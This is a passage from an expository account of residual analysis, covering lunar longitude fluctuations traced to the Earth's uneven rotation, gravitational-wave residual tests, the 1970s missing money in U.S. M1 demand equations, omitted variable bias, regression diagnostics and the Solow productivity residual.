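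Tidal friction explained the missing half. The Earth's rotation carries the tidal bulge slightly ahead of the Moon, and the Moon's pull on the bulge slows the rotation. The angular momentum the Earth loses passes to the Moon and changes its orbit. As Smith points out, the tidal effect is therefore partly a real change in the Moon's motion and partly an apparent one, which arises because the Earth's rotation was used as the clock and that clock is slowing.

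A second irregularity was harder to identify. In 1857 the German astronomer Peter Andreas Hansen published tables of the Moon that included an empirical term, which he had added to improve the fit without any basis in theory. According to Newcomb's *On the Mean Motion of the Moon*, the term gave very good agreement with observations from 1750 to 1860. Newcomb then found seventeenth-century observations in Paris that the tables did not fit. He was still working on the problem when he died in 1909. It was difficult partly because small errors in the existing lunar theory obscured the pattern.

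The theory begun by Hill and finished by Brown appeared in 1919. It contains more than 1,400 terms derived from gravity, each corresponding to some physical detail, such as the flattening of the Earth. Even so, Brown had to add one more to match the observations. He called it the Great Empirical term:

10.71″ × sin(140.0°*T* + 240.7°),

where *T* is the time in centuries since 1900. This is a wave with a period of 257 years. It described the misfit without explaining it, and it was soon failing even as a description. The figures in Brouwer (1952), in *A Study of the Changes in the Rate of Rotation*, put the Moon about 7 arcseconds ahead of Brown's tables by 1922, with the term included.

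Spencer Jones removed the term to show the whole residual. He also allowed for the tidal drift, using a value that the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter had derived from ancient eclipses. After these corrections, the Moon was about 13 arcseconds behind its calculated position in 1681, 15 ahead in 1785 and 16 behind in 1897. Smith describes the curve as a wave with a period of roughly 225 years.

### A force on the Moon or a fault in the clock

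Brown saw two possible causes, an unknown force acting on the Moon or fluctuations in the Earth's rotation. Either would leave the same residual in the Moon's longitude, so observations of the Moon alone could not distinguish them.

The two causes would affect other bodies differently. If the clock is wrong by a certain number of seconds, every body will be that many seconds ahead of or behind its predicted position. The error in angle is proportional to the body's average angular speed. The Moon moves about 13.2 degrees a day around the Earth, while Mercury moves about 4.1 degrees a day around the Sun, so the Moon's residual should be about three times Mercury's. The table gives the expected residuals when the Moon is 15 arcseconds out, which corresponds to a clock error of about 27 seconds.

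| Body | Average motion as a fraction of the Moon's | Expected residual (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1 | 15 |
| Mercury | 0.310 | 4.7 |
| Venus | 0.122 | 1.8 |
| Sun | 0.0747 | 1.1 |

The Sun is in the table because its apparent motion reflects the Earth's orbital motion. If an unknown force were acting on the Moon, there would be no reason to expect the same wave in the other three bodies, let alone in these proportions.

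The tidal drift needed separate treatment because tides alter the Moon's orbit as well as the Earth's rotation, so the Moon's share of the drift does not follow the simple proportion. Tidal friction cannot explain a wave, because it only slows the Earth. Matter moving inside the Earth can speed up or slow down the rotation, much as a spinning skater turns faster by pulling in their arms.

### Spencer Jones's test

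Spencer Jones (1939), in *The Rotation of the Earth, and the Secular Accelerations of the Sun*, wrote the residual of each of the other bodies as

*a* + *bT* + *cT*² + *Q* × *r* × *B*,

where *B* is the Moon's fluctuation at that date and *r* is the fraction in the table above. The first two terms correct the body's assumed starting position and average speed, and the third allows for the steady slowing of the Earth. *Q* should be 1 if the clock is at fault.

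Earlier estimates of *Q* had been too high. De Sitter had found 1.25 in 1927, and Spencer Jones himself had found 1.19 in 1932. In these results, the fluctuations of the Sun and planets were in the right proportion to one another but about a fifth too large compared with the Moon's. De Sitter proposed sudden and very large changes in tidal friction to explain this, but Spencer Jones thought the explanation artificial.

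He suspected the observations of the Sun instead. Observers measured the Sun's right ascension, its east–west coordinate on the sky, by timing it as it crossed the meridian. Their results varied from one observer to another and shifted when observatories changed method, first from listening to clock beats to tapping a key, and later to following the Sun with a moving wire. Both earlier analyses had also used the Sun's corrections to work out those of Venus and Mercury, so the three bodies appeared to agree partly because the same bias in the solar observations had entered all three results.

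Spencer Jones therefore turned to the Sun's declination, its north–south coordinate. Declinations fix the Sun's longitude less precisely, but he judged them much freer from systematic error. He also used the measurements of Venus and Mercury directly instead of first correcting them with a smoothed curve for the Sun. He obtained a *Q* of 1.025, with a probable error of about 0.033. When he included the right ascensions again, *Q* rose to 1.062.

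The early right ascensions vary erratically and the declinations from the same years do not, so there was a reason to change the data that did not depend on the answer. This matters because it is fair to be wary of an investigator who changes his data after getting an awkward answer. The American astronomer Gerald Clemence later reanalysed the observations of Mercury, and Brouwer reports that this confirmed the ratio between Mercury's fluctuations and the Moon's.

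With *Q* set to 1, Spencer Jones could convert each body's residual into the lunar fluctuation it implied. If the Earth's uneven rotation caused the residuals, all the results should fall on the Moon's curve. The table compares these results, in arcseconds, at six of the nineteen November transits of Mercury that he used. The values for the Sun are averages over several years, centred within a year of the transit.

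| Transit | Moon | Mercury, rescaled | Sun, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1697 | −9.1 | −16.8 | no data |
| 1743 | +7.7 | +7.3 | no data |
| 1789 | +14.7 | +14.3 | +14.7 |
| 1868 | −2.5 | −4.1 | −1.1 |
| 1881 | −10.7 | −11.3 | −12.2 |
| 1927 | −12.7 | −12.7 | −10.9 |

The transit of 1697 is the worst of the nineteen, and he gave it little weight. He discarded two other transits, those of 1740 and 1782, as badly discordant. Rescaling multiplies the errors along with the signal, by about 3 for Mercury and 13 for the Sun, so an error of half an arcsecond in the Sun's position becomes nearly 7 arcseconds. One group of solar observations from around 1820 misses the Moon's curve by 9 arcseconds, and the Venus observations scatter even more. No single point is strong evidence, so the case rests on Mercury and the Sun following the same rise and fall for well over a century.

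In terms of the earlier list of sources of discrepancy, this was instrument bias, and the instrument was the Earth.

### New clocks

In 1950 a conference in Paris recommended a new time scale, later called ephemeris time, which was based on the motions of the Sun, Moon and planets. Clemence had proposed the formula. In seconds, ephemeris time minus time by the Earth's rotation is

24.349 + 72.3165*T* + 29.949*T*² + 1.821*B*.

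The last term is the Moon's residual converted from arcseconds into seconds.

When astronomers used the Moon to set the time, any slow trend in the Moon's own motion was absorbed into the time scale, just as a fitted model can absorb the effect of a missing variable. Atomic clocks, available from 1955, kept time independently of the Moon. *The Secular Acceleration of the Moon* used atomic time to record when the Moon passed in front of stars between 1955 and 1969, and reported a further slowing of the Moon that astronomers could not have detected using ephemeris time.

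Atomic clocks also independently confirmed Spencer Jones's conclusion. Together with widely separated radio telescopes, which track the Earth's orientation by observing distant sources, they measure its rotation without relying on the theory of the Moon's orbit. According to Smith, these measurements confirmed the fluctuation and revealed smaller and faster ones. Researchers have spent decades looking for the movements of matter that cause them.

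However, the 225-year period may not reflect a real cycle. Brouwer found that the fluctuations are compatible with random changes in the Earth's rate of rotation that accumulate over time. A clock whose rate changes in this way gains for decades and then loses for decades. Its error can look like a smooth wave without any underlying cycle, so the structure in the residual was not reliable evidence of a period.

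This also affects the estimate of the steady slowing, because a long random swing can resemble a *T*² term. Spencer Jones gave the coefficient of that term for the Sun as 1.23 ± 0.04 arcseconds. Brouwer allowed for accumulated random changes and gave 1.01 ± 0.28, an uncertainty seven times as large. His figure implies that the day is lengthening by a little over a thousandth of a second per century.

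### Why the large effects had to come first

A wave of 15 arcseconds is about a 120th of the Moon's apparent width. Smith argues that many of the 1,400 gravitational terms were so large that the wave would have been hidden or distorted if Brown had left out any one of them, and that leaving out a cluster of smaller terms could have done the same. The old drift of 10 arcseconds in a century, for example, grows with the square of the time, so ignoring it would produce an error of about 60 arcseconds after two and a half centuries. Adjusting the Moon's assumed average speed would remove most of that error, but would still leave a curve of up to 10 arcseconds on top of the wave.

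The comparison with Mercury needed just as much care, because the wave there is only about 5 arcseconds high. The extra advance of Mercury's perihelion shifts the planet by more than that in a century, so tables that omitted this advance would have hidden the wave.

Smith also concludes that the residual left by Brown's theory provided evidence that the theory's gravitational terms were right. The residual had a physical source whose effects also appeared in the motions of other bodies, and errors in the gravitational terms would have spoiled this agreement. Had the theory matched the Moon's motion without an extra term, there would have been the usual doubt about how much of the match came from fitting.

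### Residuals in gravitational-wave detectors

Physicists now run a similar comparison on gravitational waves, the ripples in space that merging black holes produce. The two LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy record them. General relativity predicts the shape of the wave for black holes of given masses and spins, so analysts subtract the best-fitting waveform from the data.

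The residual is never zero, because the detectors are noisy. A real wave passes through all of them, but most of their noise is local, so the test is whether the residuals from different detectors have more in common than noise alone would produce.

*GWTC-5.0* (LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, 2026) describes the method as applied to the collaborations' latest catalogue. A program called BayesWave uses short wave packets to try to reconstruct any feature that the detectors share, without assuming anything about its source. The analysts record the value that the feature's signal-to-noise ratio has a 90 per cent probability of not exceeding. They then repeat the procedure on a null baseline of real detector noise, made up of 200 stretches of data from around the same time that contain no known signal or obvious disturbance. The *p*-value is the share of these stretches with a value at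 least as high.

For the event GW240621_195059, the fitted signal had a signal-to-noise ratio of 25.2 and the limit on the residual was 6.8. Half of the noise stretches reached at least that limit, so nothing suggests that the waveform missed anything. The noise baseline matters most for faint events. In GW240507_041632, the limit on the residual was 8.05, higher than the signal's own 6.97, but 12 per cent of the noise stretches reached the same level, so the high limit is no cause for alarm.

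The catalogue includes 72 new events from April 2024 to January 2025, with *p*-values from 0.03 to 0.99. Two events have a *p*-value of 0.03, about as many as chance would produce among 72. The collaborations conclude that all the residuals are consistent with noise.

A residual shared by several series points to something they have in common. Spencer Jones's observations of the Moon, Mercury and the Sun all depended on one clock, so their shared residual pointed to the measurement. The detectors have separate sources of noise but receive the same wave, so a residual shared between them would have pointed to the wave itself, or to an error in the predicted waveform.

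Some events reach only one working detector, so their residuals can't be compared between detectors. Qin, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *A Catalog-Wide Study of Gravitational-Wave Residuals in GWTC-4 and GWTC-5*, tested each detector separately instead. They divided the residual into small patches of time and frequency and checked whether the energies of the patches followed the distribution expected of random noise. They applied three statistical tests to 38 strong events, ten of them from a single detector, using residuals from two different waveform models. The combined *p*-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.93, which gives no sign of a shared misfit.

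They also examined events for which different waveform models imply noticeably different masses or spins. They subtracted each model's 100 best-fitting waveforms in turn, and the residuals still looked like noise almost everywhere. The main exception was one detector's record of GW241225_082815, which fell below their threshold of 0.01 on one test but passed the other two. Two models can therefore disagree about the black holes and leave equally clean residuals, because adjusting the masses and spins lets each model fit the signal. Any remaining difference is too small to see in the noise.

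A real departure from general relativity could be hidden in the same way, so *GWTC-5.0* warns that the residual test is less sensitive to any particular departure than a test designed for it. In *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* (2025), the same collaborations used a more specific test on an exceptionally loud signal. They allowed the newly merged black hole's main ringing frequency to differ from the predicted value, and found that the two matched to within a few per cent.

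## The missing money of the 1970s and tests on regression residuals

Astronomers could subtract a theory's predictions from their observations, but economists mostly have to use the predictions of a regression, a fitted model that expresses one quantity as a weighted sum of others, with weights chosen by least squares. In the mid-1970s, one of the most dependable regressions in economics, which predicted how much money Americans would hold, began to fail. By the middle of 1976, Americans held nearly $30 billion less than it predicted.

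### An equation that stopped working

The money in question was M1, which consists of cash and demand deposits (ordinary checking accounts). People hold it to make purchases, and they give up the interest they could earn by putting it elsewhere. Their holdings should therefore rise with income and fall with interest rates. Goldfeld (1976), in *The Case of the Missing Money*, used an equation of this form:

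ln *m*ₜ = *a* + *b*₁ ln *y*ₜ + *b*₂ ln *r*ₜ + *b*₃ ln *s*ₜ + *b*₄ ln *m*ₜ₋₁.

Here *m* is M1 adjusted for inflation, *y* is real national product, *r* is the interest rate on short-term company debt, and *s* is the rate on savings deposits. The last term, the previous quarter's money, allows for people adjusting their holdings gradually.

Goldfeld fitted the equation to data from 1952 to 1973 and used it to predict the next ten quarters. The table gives four of them, in billions of 1972 dollars.

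| Quarter | Actual M1 | Predicted M1 | Residual | Residual if the previous quarter's actual M1 is used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, first | 244.4 | 245.6 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 1974, fourth | 232.3 | 241.8 | −9.5 | −4.2 |
| 1975, fourth | 226.1 | 245.4 | −19.4 | −7.0 |
| 1976, second | 227.9 | 250.3 | −22.3 | −3.7 |

The final residual was 9.8 per cent of actual M1. Goldfeld had earlier fitted the same equation to data ending in mid-1971 and predicted ten quarters ahead, with an error of only 2.6 per cent. The equation for cash still worked reasonably well, so the problem was with demand deposits.

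The last column shows how easily such a failure can go unnoticed. When each prediction started from the previous quarter's actual M1, the equation was never off by more than $7 billion, because that figure already reflected the earlier shortfall.

### The search for a missing variable

Goldfeld tried many ways to fix the equation. He adjusted it for population, changed how prices entered it, and tested other interest rates. He replaced national product with bank debits, the total value of the checks people write, because national product leaves out sales of shares and existing goods, which also require money. He added net worth. He also added the highest interest rate so far, on the theory that high rates lead firms to adopt ways of managing with less cash, which they keep using after rates fall.

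Most of these changes helped only a little. The best combination, which included the peak interest rate and bank debits, cut the error for mid-1976 to 2.2 per cent, from 8.7 per cent in his revised version of the basic equation.

Goldfeld then checked whether anyone would have chosen this combination before the trouble began. He refitted both equations to data ending in each year from 1966 to 1973 and forecast the following four quarters. The combination did worse than the basic equation in six of the eight trials, and he called such results "a mirage of an explanation". Similarly, Hall's modified exponent in the law of gravity had fitted Mercury's orbit but not the Moon's.

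Dividing the residual by type of holder was more informative. Business firms accounted for about $10 billion of the nearly $19 billion shortfall, and households for almost all the rest. This narrowed the search but did not identify a cause. Goldfeld estimated that new kinds of bank account and a fall in the balances that banks required of borrowers together explained about a fifth of the error. His own efforts had left him somewhat skeptical that one equation could fit the whole period, though he allowed that someone more ingenious might find one.

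### Financial innovation as the explanation

Porter, Simpson and Mauskopf (1979), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, followed the error for three more years in *Financial Innovation and the Monetary Aggregates*. The error levelled off at about 11 per cent of M1 in 1977 and 1978, then jumped to 15.5 per cent by early 1979. They thought that companies had learned to do the same business with smaller bank balances.

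A company could, for example, write its checks on a bank that received only one batch of them each morning. By noon it knew how much it needed that day and could invest the rest. It could also have customers send payments to post office boxes that a bank emptied several times a day, and pool scattered accounts into one. Computers made these methods cheaper, and high interest rates made them more worthwhile. Large companies had reportedly begun to change their methods in about 1973, which supports the explanation independently of the residual. However, this is evidence only for the timing of the effect, not for its size, which Porter and colleagues considered very hard to isolate.

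They were less convinced that the money had moved into new assets that worked like bank deposits. The main candidates were repurchase agreements, which are short-term secured loans that firms made to banks, and money-market funds. Counting both as money reduced the shortfall at the end of 1975 only from $21.9 billion to $16.9 billion. Owners of money-market accounts also wrote only about one check a month on them, compared with twenty-two on an ordinary checking account.

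In *An Investigation of Cash Management Practices* (1984), Dotsey looked for ways to measure the change in company behaviour. His equation for demand deposits was stable from 1920 to 1965 but unstable when he extended it to 1979. He tried adding four variables: a time trend, a "ratchet" that rises when long-term interest rates are above their recent average and never falls, the price of office computers, and the number of electronic transfers over the Federal Reserve's wire network. Of these, the number of transfers most directly measures cash management, since a company that invests its spare cash overnight makes many of them. A transfer typically cost $6, so at an interest rate of 6 per cent it was worth moving $36,000 for one day.

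The count of transfers worked best, cutting the average size of the forecast errors by 52 per cent and removing the correlation between successive residuals, although the equation still failed one of the stability tests. But all four variables, even the time trend, brought the equation's coefficients back close to their earlier values. A time trend contains no information about banking, so much of the improvement came from adding any variable that rose at about the right time.

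An earlier equation that used a ratchet had tracked the missing money of the 1970s, but it went wrong in the early 1980s. Interest rates reached new peaks, so the ratchet kept rising and the equation predicted a further fall in money holdings that did not happen.

Baba, Hendry and Starr (1992), in *The Demand for M1 in the U.S.A., 1960-1988*, reported that failure and offered a rival explanation. They argued that people hold less money when long-term bonds pay well for their risk, and that earlier equations had left out the yield and the risk. Their equation fitted the whole period from 1960 to 1988, but it failed in 1974–76 without the terms for risk. They concluded that "the missing money was never gone". Hess, Jones and Porter (1998), in *The Predictive Failure of the Baba, Hendry and Starr Model of M1*, reproduced these results but found that the equation "completely breaks down" over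 longer periods.

*On the stability of money demand* (Lucas and Nicolini, 2015) attributes the instability that began in the early 1980s to the weakening of Regulation Q, which had limited the interest banks could pay on deposits. Lucas and Nicolini constructed a new measure of money whose relation to interest rates and income holds up well from 1915 to 2012, but they designed it after seeing almost all of those data.

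Better cash management probably explains much of the missing money of the 1970s, since it has a clear mechanism and independent evidence. But nobody calculated the size of its effect without using the shortfall it was supposed to explain, whereas Einstein had calculated the anomaly in Mercury's orbit without fitting his theory to it.

### What a regression hides in its slopes

Some algebra shows why a missing variable can go unnoticed for so long. Suppose that *y* depends on two variables, each measured from its average,

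*y* = *bx* + *cz* + *e*,

where *e* is noise, and that a researcher has data on *x* but not on *z*. If *z* tends to move with *x*, it can be written as *z* = *dx* + *u*, where *u* is the part of *z* that is unrelated to *x*. Substituting this into the first equation gives

*y* = (*b* + *cd*)*x* + (*cu* + *e*).

When the researcher regresses *y* on *x* alone, the fitted slope tends to *b* + *cd* as the data accumulate, and the residual tends to *cu* + *e*. The slope absorbs the part of *z* that varies with *x*, so only the rest of *z* remains in the residual.

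In a noise-free example with *b* = 2 and *c* = 3, *x* and *z* each have a variance of 1. If their correlation is 0.8, then *d* is 0.8 and the variance of *u* is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The fitted slope is 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4, more than twice the true value. The residual has a variance of 9 × 0.36 = 3.24, out of a total of 22.6 for *y*. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

| Correlation of *x* and *z* | Fitted slope (true value 2) | Residual variance | Variance of *y* | Fraction unexplained |
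|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 9.00 | 13.0 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.75 | 19.0 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 3.24 | 22.6 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 4.85 | 0.88 | 24.4 | 4% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0 | 25.0 | 0% |

As the correlation rises, the fit improves and the estimate of the slope gets worse. At a correlation of 1, the regression fits perfectly, the residual contains no trace of *z*, and the slope is two and a half times too large. Plotting the residuals against *x* would not reveal the error in any of these cases, because least squares always leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the variables in the regression. Mill's example of heat and the ellipse that absorbed part of Neptune's pull on Uranus involved the same problem.

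### Forecasts on new data

A missing variable whose effect was absorbed by a slope can show up in the errors later, because the fitted slope depends on *d*, the relation between *x* and *z* at the time. Suppose *x* and *z* stop moving together after the researcher fits the slope of 4.4. The regression still predicts 4.4*x*, while *y* is now 2*x* + 3*z*. The errors have a variance of 2.4² + 3² = 14.76, while the variance of *y* is now 13, so the researcher would do better to predict the average every time.

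Residuals also can't reveal a missing variable that barely changes. Dotsey's measures of cash management were fairly constant from 1920 to 1965, so the residuals from those years could not have shown that cash management mattered. This is why forecasting new data is such a useful test. A failed forecast shows that something has changed and roughly when, but not whether a missing variable has changed or people have begun to respond differently to the variables already in the equation.

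It helps to compare a model's forecasts with those of a very simple rule. *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) compared exchange rate models with a random walk, which predicts that the rate will stay where it is. Over horizons of one to twelve months, the random walk performed as well as any of the estimated models.

### Diagnostic tests

Researchers also have a set of standard checks on the residuals from the data they already hold.

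| Diagnostic | Procedure | What it can detect | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual plot | Plot the residuals against time, the predictors or the fitted values | Curves, uneven spread, outliers | The cause, or whether a faint pattern is chance |
| Durbin–Watson statistic | Compare each residual with the next | Similarity between neighbouring residuals | Whether a variable is missing, the curve is wrong, or shocks last more than one period |
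| Ramsey's RESET | Add the square, cube and fourth power of the fitted values to the regression | Curvature | Which variable needs a curve |
| Breusch–Pagan test | Regress the squared residuals on the predictors | Unequal variance | Why the variance differs |
| Auxiliary regression | Regress the residuals on a candidate variable | A relation with that candidate | Whether the candidate matters or only moves with something that does |

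The Durbin–Watson statistic is the sum of the squared differences between successive residuals, divided by the sum of the squared residuals. It is close to 2 when successive residuals are unrelated and close to 0 when they are nearly equal. For the thirteen residuals at the beginning of this account, which formed a wave around a straight line, it is 90/104, or 0.87. The same residuals in shuffled order give 250/104, or 2.40. Dotsey suspected a missing variable partly because the statistic was low in the extended sample. The statistic is less reliable for equations like Goldfeld's, which include the previous value of the quantity they predict, because that term pushes it towards 2.

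When a test rejects a model, the test's name does not reliably identify what is wrong. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression that lacked a needed curve, and the Breusch–Pagan test for unequal variance rejected it as firmly as RESET did. In the example with *x* and *z*, by contrast, none of the first four diagnostics would find anything if *u* varied at random from one observation to the next, even though the slope would still be 4.4 instead of 2.

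Auxiliary regression can find *z* if somebody thinks of it and measures it, but regressing the residual directly on *z* gives a coefficient of 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 instead of 3. It also appears to explain only 36 per cent of the residual, although *z* is responsible for all of it. This happens because the rest of *z*'s variation follows *x*, and the residual no longer contains anything that follows *x*. Regressing *z* on *x* first, and then the residual on what is left of *z*, which is *u*, gives the correct coefficient of 3 and explains the residual fully. A single regression on both *x* and *z* gives the same coefficient for *z* and also corrects the slope of *x*. If nobody has a candidate variable, the only option is to estimate one from the residuals of many outcomes at once, as geneticists do with surrogate variables.

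Passing the tests is weaker evidence for a model when researchers have used them to choose it. Baba and colleagues listed nine tests, including RESET and tests for correlated residuals, unequal variance and unstable coefficients, and openly described them as part of their method of designing an equation. Their equation did well on the tests but later broke down.

### Spurious regressions

Auxiliary regression can also show relations that do not exist, especially in series that drift over time. In 1974 Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of independent random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. When they regressed one series in each pair on the other, the usual test at the 5 per cent level gave a significant result in about three-quarters of the trials.

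The test assumes that each observation adds new information. A random walk wanders up or down for long stretches, and two of them often drift together or in opposite directions by chance. The residuals from regressing one on the other drift as well, so the Durbin–Watson statistic is usually very low. Granger and Newbold advised being suspicious of a regression whenever this statistic was smaller than the fraction of variance explained. Regressing the changes in one series on the changes in the other removes most of the problem, because the steps of a random walk are independent.

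The shortfall in M1 grew for most of 1974 to 1976. Many other variables also rose or fell steadily in those years, and any of them would have correlated strongly with this residual. An explanation based on such a variable therefore needs evidence from another period or source, which Goldfeld's forecasts from earlier years were meant to provide.

### Human readers and formal tests

Statisticians have long advised one another to plot residuals as well as test them, but people see patterns in random scatter. The lineup protocol addresses this by hiding the real residual plot among nineteen decoys, as in a police lineup. A computer generates the decoys from a model with nothing wrong, so they serve as a null baseline. An observer who has not seen the real plot then picks the plot that looks most different. If the model is sound, the chance of picking the real one is one in twenty.

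Li and colleagues used lineups to compare human readers with formal tests. They recruited 443 people online, who made 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 lineups. Most of the hidden plots came from simulated regressions with a known fault of varying strength, either a missing curve or unequal variance. The main comparison used lineups whose predictor values were evenly spread.

| Fault | Formal test | Rejected by the test | Rejected by human readers |
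|---|---|---|---|
| Missing curve | RESET | 69% | 32% |
| Unequal variance | Breusch–Pagan | 76% | 56% |

People noticed a fault that the test had missed in only one case, a plot of fifty points with a strong butterfly shape, for which the Breusch–Pagan test gave a *p*-value of 0.056, just above the usual cut-off. RESET struggled with one curve that had many turning points, because powers up to the fourth could not fit it. Raising the limit to the sixth power helped.

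The paper concludes that the formal tests are too sensitive because they reject models whose faults are too small to matter. That is reasonable for deciding whether a regression is good enough to use, but every fault in the comparison was real, so someone looking for a missing variable might prefer the more sensitive test. The readers were members of the public, and specialists might have noticed more.

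### When the missing variable leaves no trace

If a slope has absorbed the effect of a missing variable, no test on the residuals will reveal it. Researchers can instead use sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong the variable would have to be to change their conclusion.

In 2020 Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett expressed the strength of a missing variable as two shares, as *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) explains. Let *R*²ₓ be the share of the variation in *x* that *z* explains, and *R*²ᵧ the share of the residual variation in *y* that it explains, in both cases after allowing for any other variables in the regression. The error in the slope is then

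√[*R*²ᵧ × *R*²ₓ / (1 − *R*²ₓ)] × (standard deviation of the residual of *y*) / (standard deviation of the residual of *x*).

In the worked example, *z* explains 64 per cent of the variation in *x* and all of the residual in *y*, so the square root is 1.33. The standard deviations are 1.8 and 1, which makes the error 2.4, the gap between 4.4 and 2.

A researcher who has never measured *z* does not know the two shares but can work out which values would matter. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes two summaries that Cinelli and Hazlett recommend reporting. The robustness value is the share of both *x* and *y* that a missing variable would have to explain to reduce the slope to zero, if the two shares were equal. For the fitted slope of 4.4 it is 87 per cent. The other summary is the share of *x* that the missing variable would have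 to explain if it explained the whole residual in *y*, which here is 86 per cent. The true *z* more than doubles the slope, but it explains only 64 per cent of *x*, so it could not have produced the whole slope.

*The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* (2009) finds that the relation with *x* affects the error more than the relation with *y* does, although researchers measure the relation with *x* less often.

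Emily Oster's method, published in 2019, uses the measured variables as a guide to the missing ones. Suppose that adding the measured controls lowers a slope from 5 to 4 and raises the share of variance explained from 40 to 60 per cent. Suppose also that adding the unmeasured variables would raise that share to 80 per cent, and that they are as closely tied to *x* as the measured ones. In the simplest version of the method, they would then lower the slope from 4 to 3. The researcher can also calculate how much more closely tied to *x* the unmeasured variables would have to be than the measured ones for the slope to reach zero.

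Both assumptions in that calculation come from outside the data. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) warns that there is no general reason to expect the bias from measured variables to indicate the bias from unmeasured ones. Researchers tend to collect the variables they already believe are important, so the unmeasured ones might be weaker. But researchers can also overlook a strong variable, as economists studying money demand overlooked cash management when it hardly varied. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) adds that the data alone cannot refute even the claim that the bias is zero. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether a variable as strong as the calculation requires could plausibly exist.

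## The Solow residual: growth that capital and labour do not explain

Goldfeld's residual appeared because an equation failed, but economists calculate the Solow residual on purpose, and statistical agencies publish it every year. It is the part of a country's economic growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. The American economist Robert Solow worked out its theory in 1957. It is also called total factor productivity (TFP) growth, and many people treat it as a measure of technological progress.

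### Subtracting the inputs

Suppose that output *Y* depends on capital *K* (buildings, machines and so on), on labour *L*, and on a general level of efficiency *A*:

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*).

Over a short period, output grows by the growth of *A* plus the growth of each input multiplied by that input's elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the input alone rises by 1 per cent. Nobody observes elasticities directly, so Solow used prices instead. If competing firms pay each input the value of what one more unit of it would produce, its elasticity equals its share of total income. The residual is then

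growth of *Y* − *s*ₖ × growth of *K* − *s*ₗ × growth of *L*,

where *s*ₖ is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital and *s*ₗ the share that goes to workers.

For example, suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 4 per cent and labour by 1 per cent, and capital earns 0.3 of all income. Capital contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points and labour 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points, which leaves a residual of 1.1 points. Calculating per hour of labour gives the same residual. Output per hour grows by 2 per cent and capital per hour by 3 per cent, so capital contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points of the 2.

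The weights come from income statistics rather than a regression. Barro (1998), in *Notes on Growth Accounting*, points out that regressing output growth on input growth would attribute to the inputs any technical progress correlated with their growth. This is the problem of slopes that absorb the effect of a missing variable. Growth accounting avoids it, but only by assuming that prices measure what each input adds to output.

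### Seven-eighths of growth

Solow applied the method to the United States from 1909 to 1949, when output per hour roughly doubled. The increase in capital per hour accounted for about one-eighth of the rise, and the residual for the other seven-eighths.

A year earlier, *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870* (Abramovitz 1956) had reached a similar result by comparing the decade 1869–78 with 1944–53. Output per person quadrupled between the two periods, while hours worked per person fell by 6 per cent and capital per person tripled. Weighted by their earnings in the 1920s, labour and capital together rose by only 14 per cent per person, so output per unit of input must have risen by about 250 per cent.

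The size of the residual depends considerably on which decade's prices are used as weights. Capital earned less relative to an hour of work in the 1920s than in the 1870s, so using the 1870s as the base gives capital's growth more weight. Inputs per person then rise by 44 per cent and productivity by 175 per cent, which still leaves the residual much larger than the contribution of the inputs.

Abramovitz called the result "some sort of measure of our ignorance about the causes of economic growth". He warned that the usual statistics probably understated the inputs, because they left out spending on health, education and research that raises later output. He expected a large part of the residual to remain after better measurement.

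### Attempts to measure the inputs better

Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, tested the hypothesis that the residual would be negligible if economists measured output and inputs accurately. They started with a conventional estimate for the American private economy from 1945 to 1965 and corrected one kind of error at a time.

| Correction | Residual afterwards (per cent a year) | Share of the original residual removed | Share of output growth explained by inputs |
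|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | | 52% |
| Combine different goods and inputs using up-to-date price weights | 1.49 | 7% | 54% |
| Use better prices for buildings and equipment | 1.41 | 5% | 61% |
| Allow for how intensively firms use machines and workers | 0.96 | 28% | 72% |
| Weight each kind of capital by what it would cost to rent | 0.58 | 24% | 83% |
| Weight workers by the earnings that go with their schooling | 0.10 | 30% | 97% |

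The correction for rental cost matters because a machine that lasts a few years must earn more per year, per dollar invested, than a building that lasts decades. When firms shift from buildings to machines, the services they get from capital rise faster than its value. The correction for schooling treats higher pay as a sign of higher productivity. In the 1959 figures, a man with four years of college earned almost twice as much as one who had left school after seventh or eighth grade, so an hour of his work counted as almost twice as much labour.

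Edward Denison of the Brookings Institution had also adjusted labour for education, but his residual for 1950–62 was 1.37 points a year. In *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969), he examined why his figure differed from Jorgenson and Griliches's. Part of the difference came from the choice of years. Jorgenson and Griliches's series gives a residual of 0.30 per cent a year for their full period, but 0.74 if it starts in 1948 instead of 1945, when the American economy was still on a war footing. It also gives 0.01 per cent a year from 1950 to 1961 and 2.01 from 1961 to 1965. Business cycles explain some of that increase, but a residual that rises so much has not been fully explained.

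The largest single cause of the disagreement was the correction for how intensively firms used their capital, which had removed more than a quarter of the original residual. Jorgenson and Griliches had estimated this intensity from the use of electric motors in factories and assumed that the same trend held in the rest of the economy, which was a large extrapolation.

*The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity* (Ramey, 2021) reports that Jorgenson and Griliches later revised their study and attributed much more of growth to productivity. The revision weakened their earlier inference from the small residual that investment brings few benefits to anyone except the investor.

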